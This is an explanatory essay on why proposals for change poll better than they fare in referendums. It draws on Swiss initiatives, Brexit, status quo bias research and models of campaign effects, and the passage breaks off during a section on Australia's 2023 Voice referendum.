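# Why people support sweeping change in surveys and reject it when they have to decide, and what this means for polls on AI

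## What the gap is and how it is measured

Proposals for large changes often do well in opinion surveys and then lose, or win by less than the surveys suggested, when people have to decide. Political scientists have documented this gap mostly in referendums, where the vote comes within days of the polls. There is a similar gap between what shoppers say they will buy and what they actually buy, and surveys on regulating or pausing AI may overstate support in the same way.

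Basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone with no conditions attached, looks like a dramatic example. In spring 2016 the Berlin firm Dalia Research surveyed 10,000 people across the 28 countries of the EU. In a referendum on basic income, 64% said they would vote for it, 24% said they would vote against it and 12% said they would not vote (Basic Income Earth Network [BIEN], 2016). On 5 June Switzerland held a referendum on the idea, and 23.1% of voters supported it. *Basic income*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Karakas, 2016), reports both results a few pages apart. Subtracting one from the other gives an apparent drop of 41 points within weeks.

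Very little of that drop consists of Swiss voters changing their minds. Switzerland is not in the EU, so Dalia's sample did not cover it. The Swiss institute gfs.bern did poll there, and it found 24% in favour in late April, according to Swissinfo's *Poll finds basic income proposal doomed to fail*. Its last poll, in mid-May, had 26% for and 71% against, as Swissinfo's *Basic income initiative set for defeat* reported. That is about three points above the result, which is also the poll's margin of error. (Other figures were in circulation: The Independent's *Two thirds of the British public support a universal basic income* put likely Swiss support at around 40%, without naming a poll.)

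Dalia had also described a different proposal from the one the Swiss voted on. Its respondents were told that the income would be "high enough to cover all basic needs" and would replace other social security payments, but not who would pay for it. The Swiss voted on a constitutional amendment that fixed neither the amount nor the financing, according to the Swiss government's *“Unconditional basic income” popular initiative*. Campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children. The government put the cost at more than 200 billion francs a year and warned of spending cuts or tax rises, according to *Kein Ja, aber breite Diskussionen zur Vision eines Grundeinkommens* (Gsteiger, 2019). Opponents interviewed after the vote mainly cited the open questions about financing and the loss of incentives to work.

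### Terms

The gap is a change's support in a survey minus its support in the binding decision, in percentage points. A positive gap means support was higher in the survey. A binding decision is a choice that takes effect, such as a referendum vote, a legislature's vote or a purchase. The change option is the answer that would alter the present law or situation, and the status quo is whatever continues if the change option loses.

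The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of survey compared with the vote result. In an issue poll, pollsters ask whether people favour a policy in general, when no vote on it is coming up. In a vote-intention poll, they ask how people will vote on a measure that is on the ballot. Dalia's survey was worded like a vote, but no EU country had a referendum on basic income coming up, so it counts as an issue poll.

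Final polls are vote-intention polls from the last days before a vote. Fisher and Renwick (2016), in *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums*, studied 99 national referendums held in democracies since 1990, excluding Switzerland. For each one, they averaged up to six polls closest to the vote, none more than ten days old. The average gap was 3.3 points.

For the Swiss vote, the size of the gap depends heavily on the survey used. It is 41 points with Dalia's figure and 3 with the May poll. The European Social Survey, a large academic project, falls in between. In its 2016 round, interviewers described a basic income to Swiss respondents and mentioned that taxes would pay for it. Vlandas, a political economist who analysed the answers, reports 34.7% in favour, a gap of about 12 points.

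### Four parts of the gap

A gap can arise because the survey and the decision use different wording or involve different people, because undecided people mostly choose the same side, or because people change their minds. These effects can add up or partly cancel out, and ordinary polling error also affects the gap.

British polls on basic income show how much wording can affect support even when no vote is approaching. In Dalia's survey, 62% of British respondents backed a basic income. In the European Social Survey, which mentioned taxes, 50.8% did. In late 2015, YouGov asked whether the government should "remove all welfare benefits and state pension" and pay every citizen a flat monthly sum instead. The Independent reports that 18% agreed and 53% disagreed. The three pollsters also drew their samples differently, so wording may not explain the whole spread. A 2017 British survey gives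 a cleaner comparison because it asked the same respondents about a basic income with and without higher taxes. BIEN reports that 49% supported a basic income and 30% still did if it meant higher taxes.

People who say yes in a survey may also want to see the policy tested first, a condition they can't express in a yes-or-no referendum. When Dalia repeated its survey in 2017, 68% said they would vote for a basic income in a referendum held that day, but only 33% wanted their country to introduce it as soon as possible, according to BIEN's *Survey of 11,000 Europeans finds 68% would vote for basic income* (2017). Another 32% preferred to wait for successful experiments at home, and 16% for experiments abroad.

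The people surveyed also differ from those who vote. Dalia interviewed people aged 14 to 65, which included some who were too young to vote and excluded most pensioners. Colombo, De Rocchi and colleagues (2016) interviewed 1,513 eligible Swiss voters for *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 5. Juni 2016* and found that over-65s were significantly less likely to vote for basic income. Turnout was about 47%, so even a perfect survey of all Swiss adults would have described a different group from the one that decided.

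It is less clear how far this explains gaps in general. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, considers this explanation for US ballot measures, which are proposed laws that voters decide directly. American adults lean somewhat more liberal than those who turn out to vote, which could inflate survey support for liberal measures. But surveys also overstate support for popular conservative measures, which this difference could not explain.

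Some referendum rules widen the difference between the people surveyed and the people who vote. Where a result counts only if turnout reaches a set level, opponents can do better by staying at home than by voting no. In a 1999 Italian referendum, 91.5% of voters backed the change, but it failed because turnout was 49.6% and the threshold was 50%. Fisher and Renwick think opponents stayed away on purpose in many such votes. When they do, the yes share among voters overstates public support, and the gap between survey support and the yes vote can shrink or turn negative even though the proposal fails.

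Undecided respondents can create a gap between a poll and a vote even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 60% of respondents say yes, 25% say no and 15% are undecided. Researchers who compare polls with votes often leave out the undecided, as Fisher and Renwick do in a study of British referendums, because a result contains only yes and no votes. Yes then has 60 out of 85, or 70.6%. If everyone votes and the undecided split two to one for no, yes gains 5 of their 15 points and finishes at 65%, which is 5.6 points below the adjusted poll figure. Compared with the raw 60%, the same result is a gain of 5 points, so whether support appears to fall or rise depends on which figure the analyst starts from.

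The general rule is short. If everyone votes and the decided vote as they said they would, then

gap = u × (s − p)

where u is the undecided share of the sample, s is the yes share among the decided and p is the yes share among the undecided once they choose. In the example that is 0.15 × (0.706 − 0.333), or 0.056. The gap vanishes if the undecided split the way everyone else did. It can never exceed u × s, here 10.6 points, which is what happens if all of them vote no.

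This ceiling gives a rough test for the rest of the gap, which comes from opinions that change. On the day Swiss voters rejected basic income, they also voted on "Pro Service public", an initiative launched by consumer magazines to improve services at the post office, the railways and the telecom company Swisscom, and to limit their top managers' pay. Swissinfo reported that in April 58% of respondents supported it and opponents trailed by more than 30 points. Even if every undecided respondent had voted no, it would have won with 58%, but it got only 32.4%.

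Most of those missing 26 points must be people who moved from yes to no, because the wording was settled, the electorate was the same, and pollsters had already seen support fall sharply by mid-May. Some may be supporters who did not vote. Support for basic income, by far the more radical of the two proposals, went from 24% to 26% to 23.1% over the same weeks.

Swiss opinion moved just as sharply in 2025 over an initiative to require national service of everyone. Supporters and opponents were level in October, but 64% were against it by 8 November, according to bluewin's *Federal vote Service-citoyen and inheritance tax initiatives fail* (2025). On 30 November the initiative won 15.9% of the vote, one of the lowest shares since Swiss women gained the vote, according to gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse November 2025* (2026).

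The gap between an issue poll and a referendum result can contain all four parts at once. Final polls remove most of the wording problem, and they remove some of the difference in people if the pollster screens for likely voters. The rest is hard to divide. Fisher and Renwick suggest that in the British referendums undecided voters may have split towards the status quo, or there may have been a late swing, but they do not choose between the two explanations. A pollster would have to interview the same people before and after the vote to tell them apart.

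### Which option is the change?

Every figure for the gap depends on which answer is counted as change, and people disagree about that. In July 2015 Greek voters decided whether to accept creditors' bailout terms. Fisher and Renwick counted acceptance as change. Polls averaged 48% for acceptance and 38.7% voted for it, so the polls overstated support for change by 9.3 points, as expected. A reader objected in the comments that rejection was the bigger change because it came close to leaving the euro. If rejection is counted as change, the gap becomes minus 9.3 points.

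Fisher and Renwick list 20 referendums in which final polls put the change option between 45% and 55%, with an average gap of 1.7 points. Switching which Greek option counts as change would alone cut that average to 0.8 points.

Another reader raised the French votes on European treaties in 1992 and 2005, in which Fisher and Renwick count a yes as a vote for change. The governing party and the main opposition leaders backed the 1992 treaty as the next step in a process already under way, so many voters may have seen a no as the bigger change. Campaigners know that people can dispute which option counts as change. Before Britain's vote on leaving the EU, the Leave campaigner Daniel Hannan accepted that voters avoid risk, and argued that they should see staying as riskier.

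It is harder to say which option counts as change when a new law is meant to stop a situation from changing. In June 2026 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to cap the country's population at 10 million. A projection put support at about 45%, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss reject 10 million population cap in referendum, avoiding EU clash* (2026). In law, the cap was the change option because it would have been a new rule. But the population, then 9.1 million, had grown far faster than in the surrounding EU, and the cap was meant to stop that growth.

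CNA's *Swiss reject population cap in referendum, avoiding EU clash and cheering business* (2026) reported that polls had forecast a close outcome and that the no side won more clearly than many analysts expected. This looks like another late move to the status quo if the cap is the change, but a move away from it if continued population growth is the change. Treating current law as the status quo is the easier rule to apply consistently, though voters may not see it that way.

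### Four views of why the gap exists

There are four main explanations, and more than one can hold for the same vote.

- People draw back from uncertain change: once a choice will take effect, they think harder about what could go wrong and prefer what they already know.
- Campaigns wear support down, because many early supporters have not yet heard the case against a proposal and some leave when they do.
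- Surveys and ballots ask different questions, so a person can sincerely favour a goal in an interview and sincerely reject a particular law, with its costs and details, in the voting booth.
- Polls mostly get it right, and the gap seems larger than it is because people remember the spectacular misses.

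## The view that people draw back from uncertain change

People risk nothing by telling a pollster that they favour a change, but a vote or a purchase might leave them worse off if the change goes badly. When their answer can take effect, they have more reason to ask what could go wrong, and they know less about how a new arrangement will work than about the one they live with. This is the main argument that deciding makes people cautious. It is stronger for purchases than for referendums, because a single vote almost never settles a referendum. The argument applies to referendums only if people vote as though their own vote might decide the result.

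### Loss aversion and status quo bias

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Suppose a reform would give a household £100 a month in services and cost it £60 in tax. The household would be £40 better off, but if it counts losses double, the £60 feels like £120 and the reform looks like a bad deal. If the reform were already in force, repealing it would mean giving up £100 to get £60 back, so the same household would want to keep it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) linked people's attachment to existing arrangements to loss aversion in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*.

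A 1993 study of car insurance found this kind of reversal in two US states. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with a full right to sue, and 75% kept it rather than give up part of it for a lower premium. Drivers in New Jersey started with a limited right, and only 20% chose to pay more for the full one, according to Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) in *Revisiting the status quo bias*.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) reported the classic experiments in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave a questionnaire of decision problems to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. Each problem had a neutral version, in which every option was new, and other versions that presented one option as the existing arrangement. No student saw two versions of the same problem.

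In one problem, students chose how a road safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways. Of those who saw four possible splits in neutral wording, 18% chose to give 70% of the money to cars. Among students who read that the commission already divided its budget that way, 52% chose that option. Among those who read that it used a different split, 16% chose it. The groups were small (28 students saw the neutral version), and most of the other effects were weaker.

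Pooling all the problems, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that two equations fitted the results:

share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its neutral share

share choosing an option when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × its neutral share

Two options that split people evenly in neutral wording would therefore split them about 59 to 41 in favor of whichever one was the status quo. If the second equation held for a referendum, a change would need just over 60% support in neutral wording to get half the vote. That gap of about 10 points is three times the average gap Fisher and Renwick found between final polls and referendum results. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also used an election as an illustration but warned readers to treat it as a metaphor, and the same warning applies here.

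A bigger problem with the extrapolation is that status quo bias alone doesn't produce a gap. If people favour the existing law as much in the interview as in the voting booth, the bias lowers support equally in both and leaves no gap. The view can explain the gap only if people give the status quo more weight when they decide than when they answer a survey.

Polls plausibly overstate support for change when they leave out the status quo. Many issue polls never mention the present law, so some researchers run experiments in which they tell half the respondents that a policy would change it. Coca-Cola's blind tastings in the 1980s had a similar omission. Even loyal Coke drinkers preferred a new recipe by a large margin, but they didn't know which drink was the familiar one. Once both were on sale under their own names, the old recipe outsold the new one by three to one.

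Regret may also matter more in a real decision than in a survey. Xiao and colleagues note in their review of possible causes that people often feel worse about a bad outcome if their own action caused it than if they did nothing. Answering a poll doesn't bring about any outcome, so respondents have nothing to regret.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, because people have lived with a real status quo and may feel committed to it. They checked this against Harvard employees' health plans. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of those who had just joined. Only about 3% of employees switched plans in a typical year.

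Some of this loyalty was probably sensible, since Blue Cross let patients keep their own doctor and several rival plans were unfamiliar. But when Blue Cross offered a cheaper version of the same plan, 466 people, or 5% of all enrollees, switched to it from the standard version in one year. Enrollees were much more willing to make a small change than a large one.

The experiments have held up fairly well. Xiao and colleagues published their analysis plan, then repeated four of the problems with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in three: the road safety budget, an investment and a choice between jobs. The effect was strongest for the budget, the only problem about public policy. They found little or no bias in the fourth problem, choosing the colour of a new car, although the students in the original experiments had shown plenty.

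They suggest that a buyer can change the colour just by asking the dealer and knows exactly what will arrive, while a new job or a new budget might turn out badly. If so, trouble and uncertainty put people off more than newness does. But they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, which cover only four problems.

### How careful voters can reject a good reform

Voters can also reject a reform out of caution when none of them is biased. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) modeled rational voters who weigh gains and losses equally. These voters know exactly how many people a reform will help, but some don't know whether they will benefit themselves.

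Take 100 voters. Forty of them know that they will gain 1, which could stand for £1,000 a year. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of the 60 can tell in advance which it will be. Each has a one in three chance of gaining and a two in three chance of losing, and so expects

(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × −1) = −1/3

They all vote no, and the reform fails by 40 to 60, even though 60 people would have gained. If a government imposed it anyway, the 20 who gained would discover they were better off and join the original 40 supporters. A vote to repeal it would then fail, also by 40 to 60.

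This result holds for a range of numbers. With 40 certain winners, voters reject a reform that would benefit a majority whenever between 11 and 29 of the 60 unsure voters stand to gain. Loss aversion widens that range. If losses count twice as much as gains, the unsure voters reject the reform unless more than 40 of them stand to gain.

Fernandez and Rodrik had trade reform in mind. Authoritarian governments opened up trade in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, in Chile in the 1970s and in Turkey in the 1980s. Businesses opposed each reform beforehand, when it was hard to predict which firms would do well, but defended it firmly once it was in place. Approval of some contested policies in democracies has also risen after they started.

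Uncertainty can also lead people to support a change that leaves most of them worse off. In another of their examples, 10 voters in 100 know that they will gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects a small gain of about 0.015, so all 100 vote yes, and 70 of them end up worse off.

Fernandez and Rodrik still think uncertainty favours the status quo in the long run, because voters learn only from the reforms they pass. They can repeal a bad reform once they find out it has hurt them, but if they reject a good one, they get no new reason to change their minds.

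A published comment on the model, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), disputes its account of repeal. Once a reform is in force, people have an incentive to move into work it rewards. They may then vote to keep a reform they would have rejected if they had known its effects from the start. Bad reforms can therefore last too, which weakens the claim that uncertainty works mainly against change, although the basic example still holds.

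The model can explain a gap between surveys and votes if people answer surveys with the country in mind but vote with their own income in mind. All 100 voters in the first example know that total gains exceed total losses, so they could all honestly tell a pollster that the reform would be good for the country, but only 40 would vote for it.

Real respondents are unlikely to separate the two questions that cleanly, but this kind of split is more likely when a proposal leaves open who will pay. Swiss opponents of basic income complained that the proposal there did so. They had the same worry in April as in June, however, so it doesn't show up as a fall in support in the Swiss polls.

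### Does a distant choice feel different?

Construal level theory, an influential idea in psychology, seems to provide the missing step. According to the theory, people think about distant events in terms of their aims and about near ones in terms of practical details. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love when the wedding is a year away, and about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel when it is the next day.

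In the theory, an event can be distant because it is far off in time or because it may never happen. A policy in an issue poll is usually both. If the theory is right, respondents judge the policy's aim, while voters a week from a referendum judge its drawbacks and whether it can work. This would explain the gap, but the evidence for the theory is weak.

Calderon and colleagues coordinated tests with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. To test the effect of time, they asked participants to imagine doing 19 activities either tomorrow or next year, and to choose a concrete or an abstract description of each. Participants who imagined next year chose the abstract description 9.41 times on average, compared with 9.09 times for those who imagined tomorrow. The difference is 0.08 standard deviations, down from 0.92 in the original 1998 experiment. In a separate test, making an event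 less likely had no detectable effect.

Reliably detecting an effect that small would take almost 5,000 participants, and the typical earlier study had 70. A second team repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies, with 6,513 participants in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, according to the *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science.

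In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory reply that many of Calderon's participants were inattentive or weren't native speakers of the language of the study, and that some translations and instructions were poor. They also report a new experiment that finds an effect of time. Inattention doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the estimate for time stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues left out everyone who had failed a comprehension check. The other objections are harder to rule out.

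These studies tested how people describe activities, and none involved voting. Voters may well think more about the drawbacks of a change as a referendum approaches, but if they do, the more likely reason is that campaigners and journalists keep mentioning them.

### Brexit

The obvious objection to this view is the British vote of June 2016 to leave the EU. In polls taken between September 2015 and February 2016, Leave averaged 47%, excluding the undecided. It then won with 51.9%, so support for a large and uncertain change had grown by about 5 points.

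The same referendum also provides some of the most direct evidence for this view. In *The UK's referendum on EU membership of June 2016*, Fisher and Renwick (2018) used an online British Election Study survey from April 2016, which asked 30,895 people how leaving would affect ten things, including the economy, immigration and their own finances. They compared people who said they didn't know with people who expected things to stay about the same. Neither group was predicting harm, so a difference between them should reflect uncertainty rather than pessimism.

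Earlier researchers had asked people to rate the risk of leaving from 0 to 10. Fisher and Renwick object that someone who calls leaving very risky is confident that it would be dangerous, not uncertain about it.

People who didn't know what leaving the EU would change leaned towards Remain. In the statistical model without controls, a person who expected no change on any of the ten issues had a 53% chance of favouring Leave. Adding up the model's estimates for "don't know" gives a chance of about 37% for someone who answered that way on all ten.

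The combined effect of "don't know" answers looks more solid than the results for individual issues. Answering "don't know" was associated with support for Remain on seven issues, but the link was statistically significant on only two. On the other three (British influence, big companies leaving and Scottish independence), it was associated with support for Leave, and all three links were significant. Fisher and Renwick attribute the weak individual results to overlap between the questions and rely on the combined effect, which is about as large when they control for earlier voting intentions and many other factors. This is decent evidence that uncertain people leaned towards Remain, though it can't prove that uncertainty caused the lean.

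The lean added little to Remain's vote. People who were still undecided in the last two weeks, and who then voted, split 53 to 47 for Remain. If one voter in ten was undecided at that point, this raised Remain's share by only about a third of a percentage point compared with an even split. Meanwhile, 4% of those surveyed in the final fortnight had moved from Remain to Leave since April, and 2% had moved the other way.

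Immigration was the main concern that outweighed caution. In April, 54% of respondents expected it to fall if Britain left and 10% expected it to rise, and most people wanted it to fall. On the economy, 32% expected things to get worse, 24% expected them to get better and 33% expected little change. Most voters therefore believed leaving would bring a benefit they wanted, while many doubted it would do economic harm. Uncertainty puts people off a change mainly when they are unsure of its benefits, and in this case they were more unsure of the harm.

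### When the status quo looks risky

Leave campaigners also tried to make staying look dangerous. Their chief executive, Matthew Elliott, said that a key aim was to "show the status quo wasn't an option". They warned that Turkey might join the EU and that the EU might create its own army, and they handed out condoms with the slogan "It's riskier to stay in". A researcher who studies referendums argued in The Conversation after the vote that voters had no safe option, because each side had presented the other's choice as a huge gamble.

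It is unclear how far this worked. The Remain campaign's internal analysis found that a narrow majority in the key groups of swing voters thought staying was the riskier choice. Fisher and Renwick found no sign that undecided voters came to see Leave as safer, and their data show a swing of about one point to Remain in the last few days.

In the model of the 100 voters, a threatening status quo could change the result. Suppose that keeping the old policy would now leave every voter 0.5 worse off, and that the reform would prevent this. The 60 unsure voters still expect to lose a third from the reform, but that is better than losing half. They all switch to yes, and the reform that failed by 40 to 60 passes unanimously. Real voters don't all switch together like this, but Fernandez and Rodrik observe that governments have almost always made their big trade reforms during an economic crisis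 or a change of regime, when carrying on as before was least attractive.

People also vote no for reasons that have little to do with risk. Some don't understand a complicated proposal, and others want to punish the government that put it forward, according to the article in The Conversation. A late move to the status quo therefore doesn't prove that voters are being cautious.

The view also cannot be refuted if analysts decide which option looked risky only after they know the result. The British Election Study avoided this problem in April 2016 by asking people about both options before they voted. Respondents who felt surer about what would happen if Britain left the EU were more likely to favour leaving, and the same was true of staying. This is consistent with people disliking whichever future they find harder to predict, which for some voters was staying in the EU.

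## The view that campaigns wear support down

A voter can turn against a proposal after hearing a good argument against it for the first time, without becoming any more cautious. On this view, early supporters mean what they tell pollsters, but most have heard only the case for the proposal, because sponsors start publicising it long before anyone has much reason to campaign against it. If this is right, support should fall during the campaign, fall most for unfamiliar proposals, and hold up where opponents are weak or people already know the arguments.

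### How people arrive at a survey answer

The best-known account of why opinions move so easily comes from the political scientist John Zaller. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people don't have a ready-made opinion on each policy. They have a mixture of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other. The model makes three assumptions:

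- Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
- They answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
- Chance partly decides which ones come to mind, but recent thoughts are more likely to.

In a 1987 survey, interviewers asked several hundred Americans about jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans, in May and again in June. They had some respondents talk through each issue before answering, and about three-quarters of these respondents showed some sign of conflicting views. In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education.

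Random variation in individual answers mostly cancels out across a large sample. A campaign can lower support because it changes the mix of considerations people hold. According to Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), people must receive an argument before they can accept it, and they tend to reject arguments that clash with their political leanings. The arguments they accept join the considerations they already hold.

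Suppose every voter starts with four reasons to support a proposal and two to oppose it. Some voters answer with the first reason that comes to mind. Others think of three reasons and take the side that at least two of them favour.

| | For | Against | Yes, if one comes to mind | Yes, if three come to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| Supporters add one, opponents add four | 5 | 6 | 45% | 42% |
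| Each side adds four | 8 | 6 | 57% | 62% |

Support falls sharply in the second row even though no voter has given up any reason for liking the proposal. It also falls when each side adds four arguments, because an evenly matched campaign pulls lopsided opinion towards the middle. But in this model, a majority can become a minority only if voters accept more arguments from the opponents than from the supporters.

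Zaller still defended his core model in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), but said that his book had overstated how far politicians shape opinion. Some opinions, such as hatred of taxes, are hard to change and may not show up in polls until something brings them out. So a campaign may sometimes reveal opposition that early polls missed, rather than create it.

### Leads that disappeared

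In *Opinion change and voting behaviour in referendums*, LeDuc (2002) argues that opinion is often more volatile in referendums than in elections. Most voters know the parties before an election campaign starts, but in a referendum the issue may be new to them and their own party may be divided, so they have to learn about it during the campaign.

Renwick (2014), in *Don't trust your poll lead*, extended LeDuc's figures to 34 referendums. For each, he compared the yes vote with polls from the last month of the campaign, leaving out the undecided. Support for yes, which almost always meant change, fell in 23 referendums and rose in 11. The falls added up to 13 times the total of the rises.

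One of his examples is Ireland's October 2013 vote on abolishing its Senate. For years, polls had shown a majority for abolition, but the lead disappeared in the final months as voters began to worry about giving the government too much power. Another is Britain's 2011 referendum on the alternative vote (AV), a system in which voters rank the candidates. The Liberal Democrats had pressed for a referendum on electoral reform because they thought the public wanted it.

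British polls show how quickly support can fall. Three weeks before the AV vote, online polls had support at 49%, according to Kellner (2016), in *Don't celebrate too soon, Brexiters*. Support was 43% with ten days to go and 39% in the final online polls, and AV got 32.1% of the vote. Telephone polls started lower, at 44%, and ended much closer to the result. In Scotland's 1979 referendum on creating a devolved assembly, support fell from 64% to 50% in just over two weeks, and 51.6% voted in favour.

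It's unclear from these figures whether arguments or caution changed people's minds. Renwick thinks the main reason is that uncertain voters stick with what they know, which is the first view. He adds that the effect is stronger when a reform sounds appealing before people have thought about it, and many people only start thinking about it during the campaign. Kellner makes a similar point about attention. Weeks before the 2016 EU referendum, a YouGov poll found that 45% of Labour voters didn't know that most Labour MPs wanted to stay in.

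The two devolution votes of September 1997 are more informative, because Scotland and Wales were both considering a major change with uncertain effects. In Wales, supporters outnumbered opponents by almost two to one three weeks before the vote, but only 50.3% voted yes. In Scotland, support barely moved, and 74.3% voted yes.

Kellner argues that support held because Scottish parties, businesses, unions and churches had worked out the plan together over several years. Only the Conservatives stood apart, and they had just lost all their Scottish seats. Renwick says Scots had already made up their minds. On both accounts, a large change kept its support when the campaign produced few new arguments against it, which voters' caution alone doesn't explain.

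### Why opponents have the easier task

The campaign for a proposal has to defend all of it, while opponents can attack whichever part each voter likes least. Suppose that 60% of voters favour a plan and that opponents have five objections, each of which would put off one supporter in ten. If the objections work independently, about 59% of supporters (0.9⁵) will still back the plan after hearing all five, and support will fall from 60% to about 35% of voters.

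This assumes that voters reject a proposal over a single doubt. In Zaller's model a doubt counts for less, because voters average it with their other considerations. Voters probably do some of both. They also already know the faults of the present system, so supporters of change who attack it often tell them nothing new.

Opponents can attack a proposal without disputing its principle. The campaign against AV claimed that the new system would cost £250 million and tied the proposal to Nick Clegg, the unpopular Liberal Democrat leader. In Switzerland in 2018, two proposals on food standards lost about a third of their support between mid-August and early September. The pollster Lukas Golder told Swissinfo that opponents had successfully pointed out the proposals' weaknesses.

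### Swiss popular initiatives

Those food proposals were popular initiatives, constitutional amendments that citizens can bring to a national vote by collecting 100,000 signatures. Swiss pollsters consider it normal for initiatives to lose support during the campaign. The pattern is easy to follow because gfs.bern polls voters twice before each voting day for the public broadcaster SRG.

| Initiative | Vote | Yes in first poll | Yes vote | Fall in points |
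|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civic duty (national service for everyone) | November 2025 | 48% | 15.9% | 32 |
| Food security | September 2026 | 47% | 27.5% | 20 |
| Stricter neutrality | September 2026 | 42% | 29.9% | 12 |
| Population cap of 10 million | June 2026 | 47% | 45.2% | 2 |

These four cases are recent examples rather than a random sample, but the differences between them fit the idea of untested support. gfs.bern's *1. SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 27 September 2026* (2026) found that in August 2026, 73% of likely voters had firm voting intentions on the neutrality initiative and 60% did on the food security initiative. Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reported that the food security initiative then lost more support than the neutrality initiative. Support for the population cap hardly moved from the even split reported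 in Le News' *Swiss poll points to tight races on population cap and civil service* (2026). Swiss voters had argued about immigration for decades and had already voted on limiting it in 2014 and 2020.

The civic duty initiative comes closest to the worked example. The *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 30 November 2025* (Schena, 2025) found that support had fallen 16 points in a month, and a second pollster, 20 Minuten/Tamedia (2025), measured a 23-point fall. Swissinfo reported that 64% of voters still thought universal service would strengthen solidarity and a sense of responsibility, which was a reason to vote yes, but they had since found stronger reasons to vote no.

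The neutrality initiative is harder to explain just by voters' exposure to both sides. It started below 50%, so an evenly matched campaign should have raised its support. Instead it lost 12 points, which means opponents had better arguments, more trusted messengers or a more receptive audience. Caution could be one reason the audience was receptive.

Proposals from the Swiss government and parliament can help separate the two explanations, because they often involve change too. If voters simply became more cautious as the vote approached, these proposals should also lose support. They usually gain it, according to Golder, Mousson and colleagues (2024), in *2. SRG-Trendumfrage zur Abstimmung vom 24. November 2024*. In the November 2024 campaign, however, four government proposals lost between four and nine points in a month, which the pollsters called the exception.

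Voters therefore seem to move towards the side the political establishment takes, at least in Switzerland. Before a vote on cash in March 2026, for example, campaigners proposed an amendment to protect notes and coins, and parliament put forward its own version. Mousson (2026) reported in *1. SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 8 March 2026* that both had majority support in January. Parliament's version won with 73.4%, while the campaigners' version got 45.6% (gfs.bern, 2026).

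Some of this movement comes from people learning where their own party stands. In 2024 supporters of the Green Liberal party backed stricter rules on subletting at first, but stopped after the party's advice to vote no reached them. Petitpas and Sciarini, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns*, cite studies based on repeated interviews with the same Swiss voters. Many voters changed their intentions, and campaigns tended to bring those intentions into line with party loyalties. Their own study of four votes in Switzerland and California found that campaigns also help people vote in line with their views on the arguments, though much more in some votes than in others.

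News coverage may add to the effect. The media research centre fög at the University of Zurich tracks the tone of reporting before Swiss votes. Its *Abstimmungsmonitor* (2025) reports that coverage tends to favour government proposals and to be critical of popular initiatives.

Disagreement among politicians also seems to hurt initiatives in the United States. Cummins (2023), in *Are Initiatives an End-Run Around the Legislative Process*, studied California's initiatives from 1912 to 2020 and found that they won less support when control of the state government was split between parties. He suggests that the conflict that blocked a bill in the legislature can reappear among voters.

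### Does money work better for the no side?

American researchers long believed that campaigns wear support down, because ballot measures tended to fail when opponents spent heavily, while heavy spending by supporters seemed to achieve little. Later work on California undermines this view. Stratmann (2006), in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?*, compared television advertising in different parts of the state and found that supporters' spending was at least as effective as opponents'.

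In *Financing Direct Democracy*, de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011) offer an explanation for the older result. Supporters spend most when their measure is in trouble, so a simple comparison shows high spending by supporters alongside frequent defeats. After correcting for this in data on California measures from 1976 to 2004, the researchers found that spending on each side had a strong effect.

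Campaign spending doesn't explain the Swiss falls in support very well either. Each side of the civic duty campaign declared a budget of about 0.3 million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Final figures for the popular vote on 30 November 2025*. On the same day, the Swiss voted on an inheritance tax for the very rich. The budgets for that campaign were 0.4 million francs in favour and 3.67 million against. Between gfs.bern's two polls, support fell by 4 points for the tax and 16 for civic duty. But support for the tax started lower, at 34%, and more people had firm views on it.

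Barbieri (2025), in *How People Make Up their Minds*, linked Swiss voters' exposure to campaign advertising with their voting intentions. Ads did persuade voters, but only those who saw a great many of them, and mainly those who knew and cared about politics. If opponents have an advantage, it probably comes more from what they can say and who says it than from getting more persuasion for each franc or dollar they spend.

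### Australia's Voice referendum

In 2023 Australians voted on whether to write an Indigenous Voice into the constitution. The Voice would have been a permanent body advising parliament and the government on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Anthony Albanese had promised the referendum when he won the May 2022 election. The Nationals, the smaller party in the opposition coalition, came out against the Voice that November, and the larger Liberal Party followed in April 2023. All eight referendums that Australians had passed until then had the backing of both main sides of politics.

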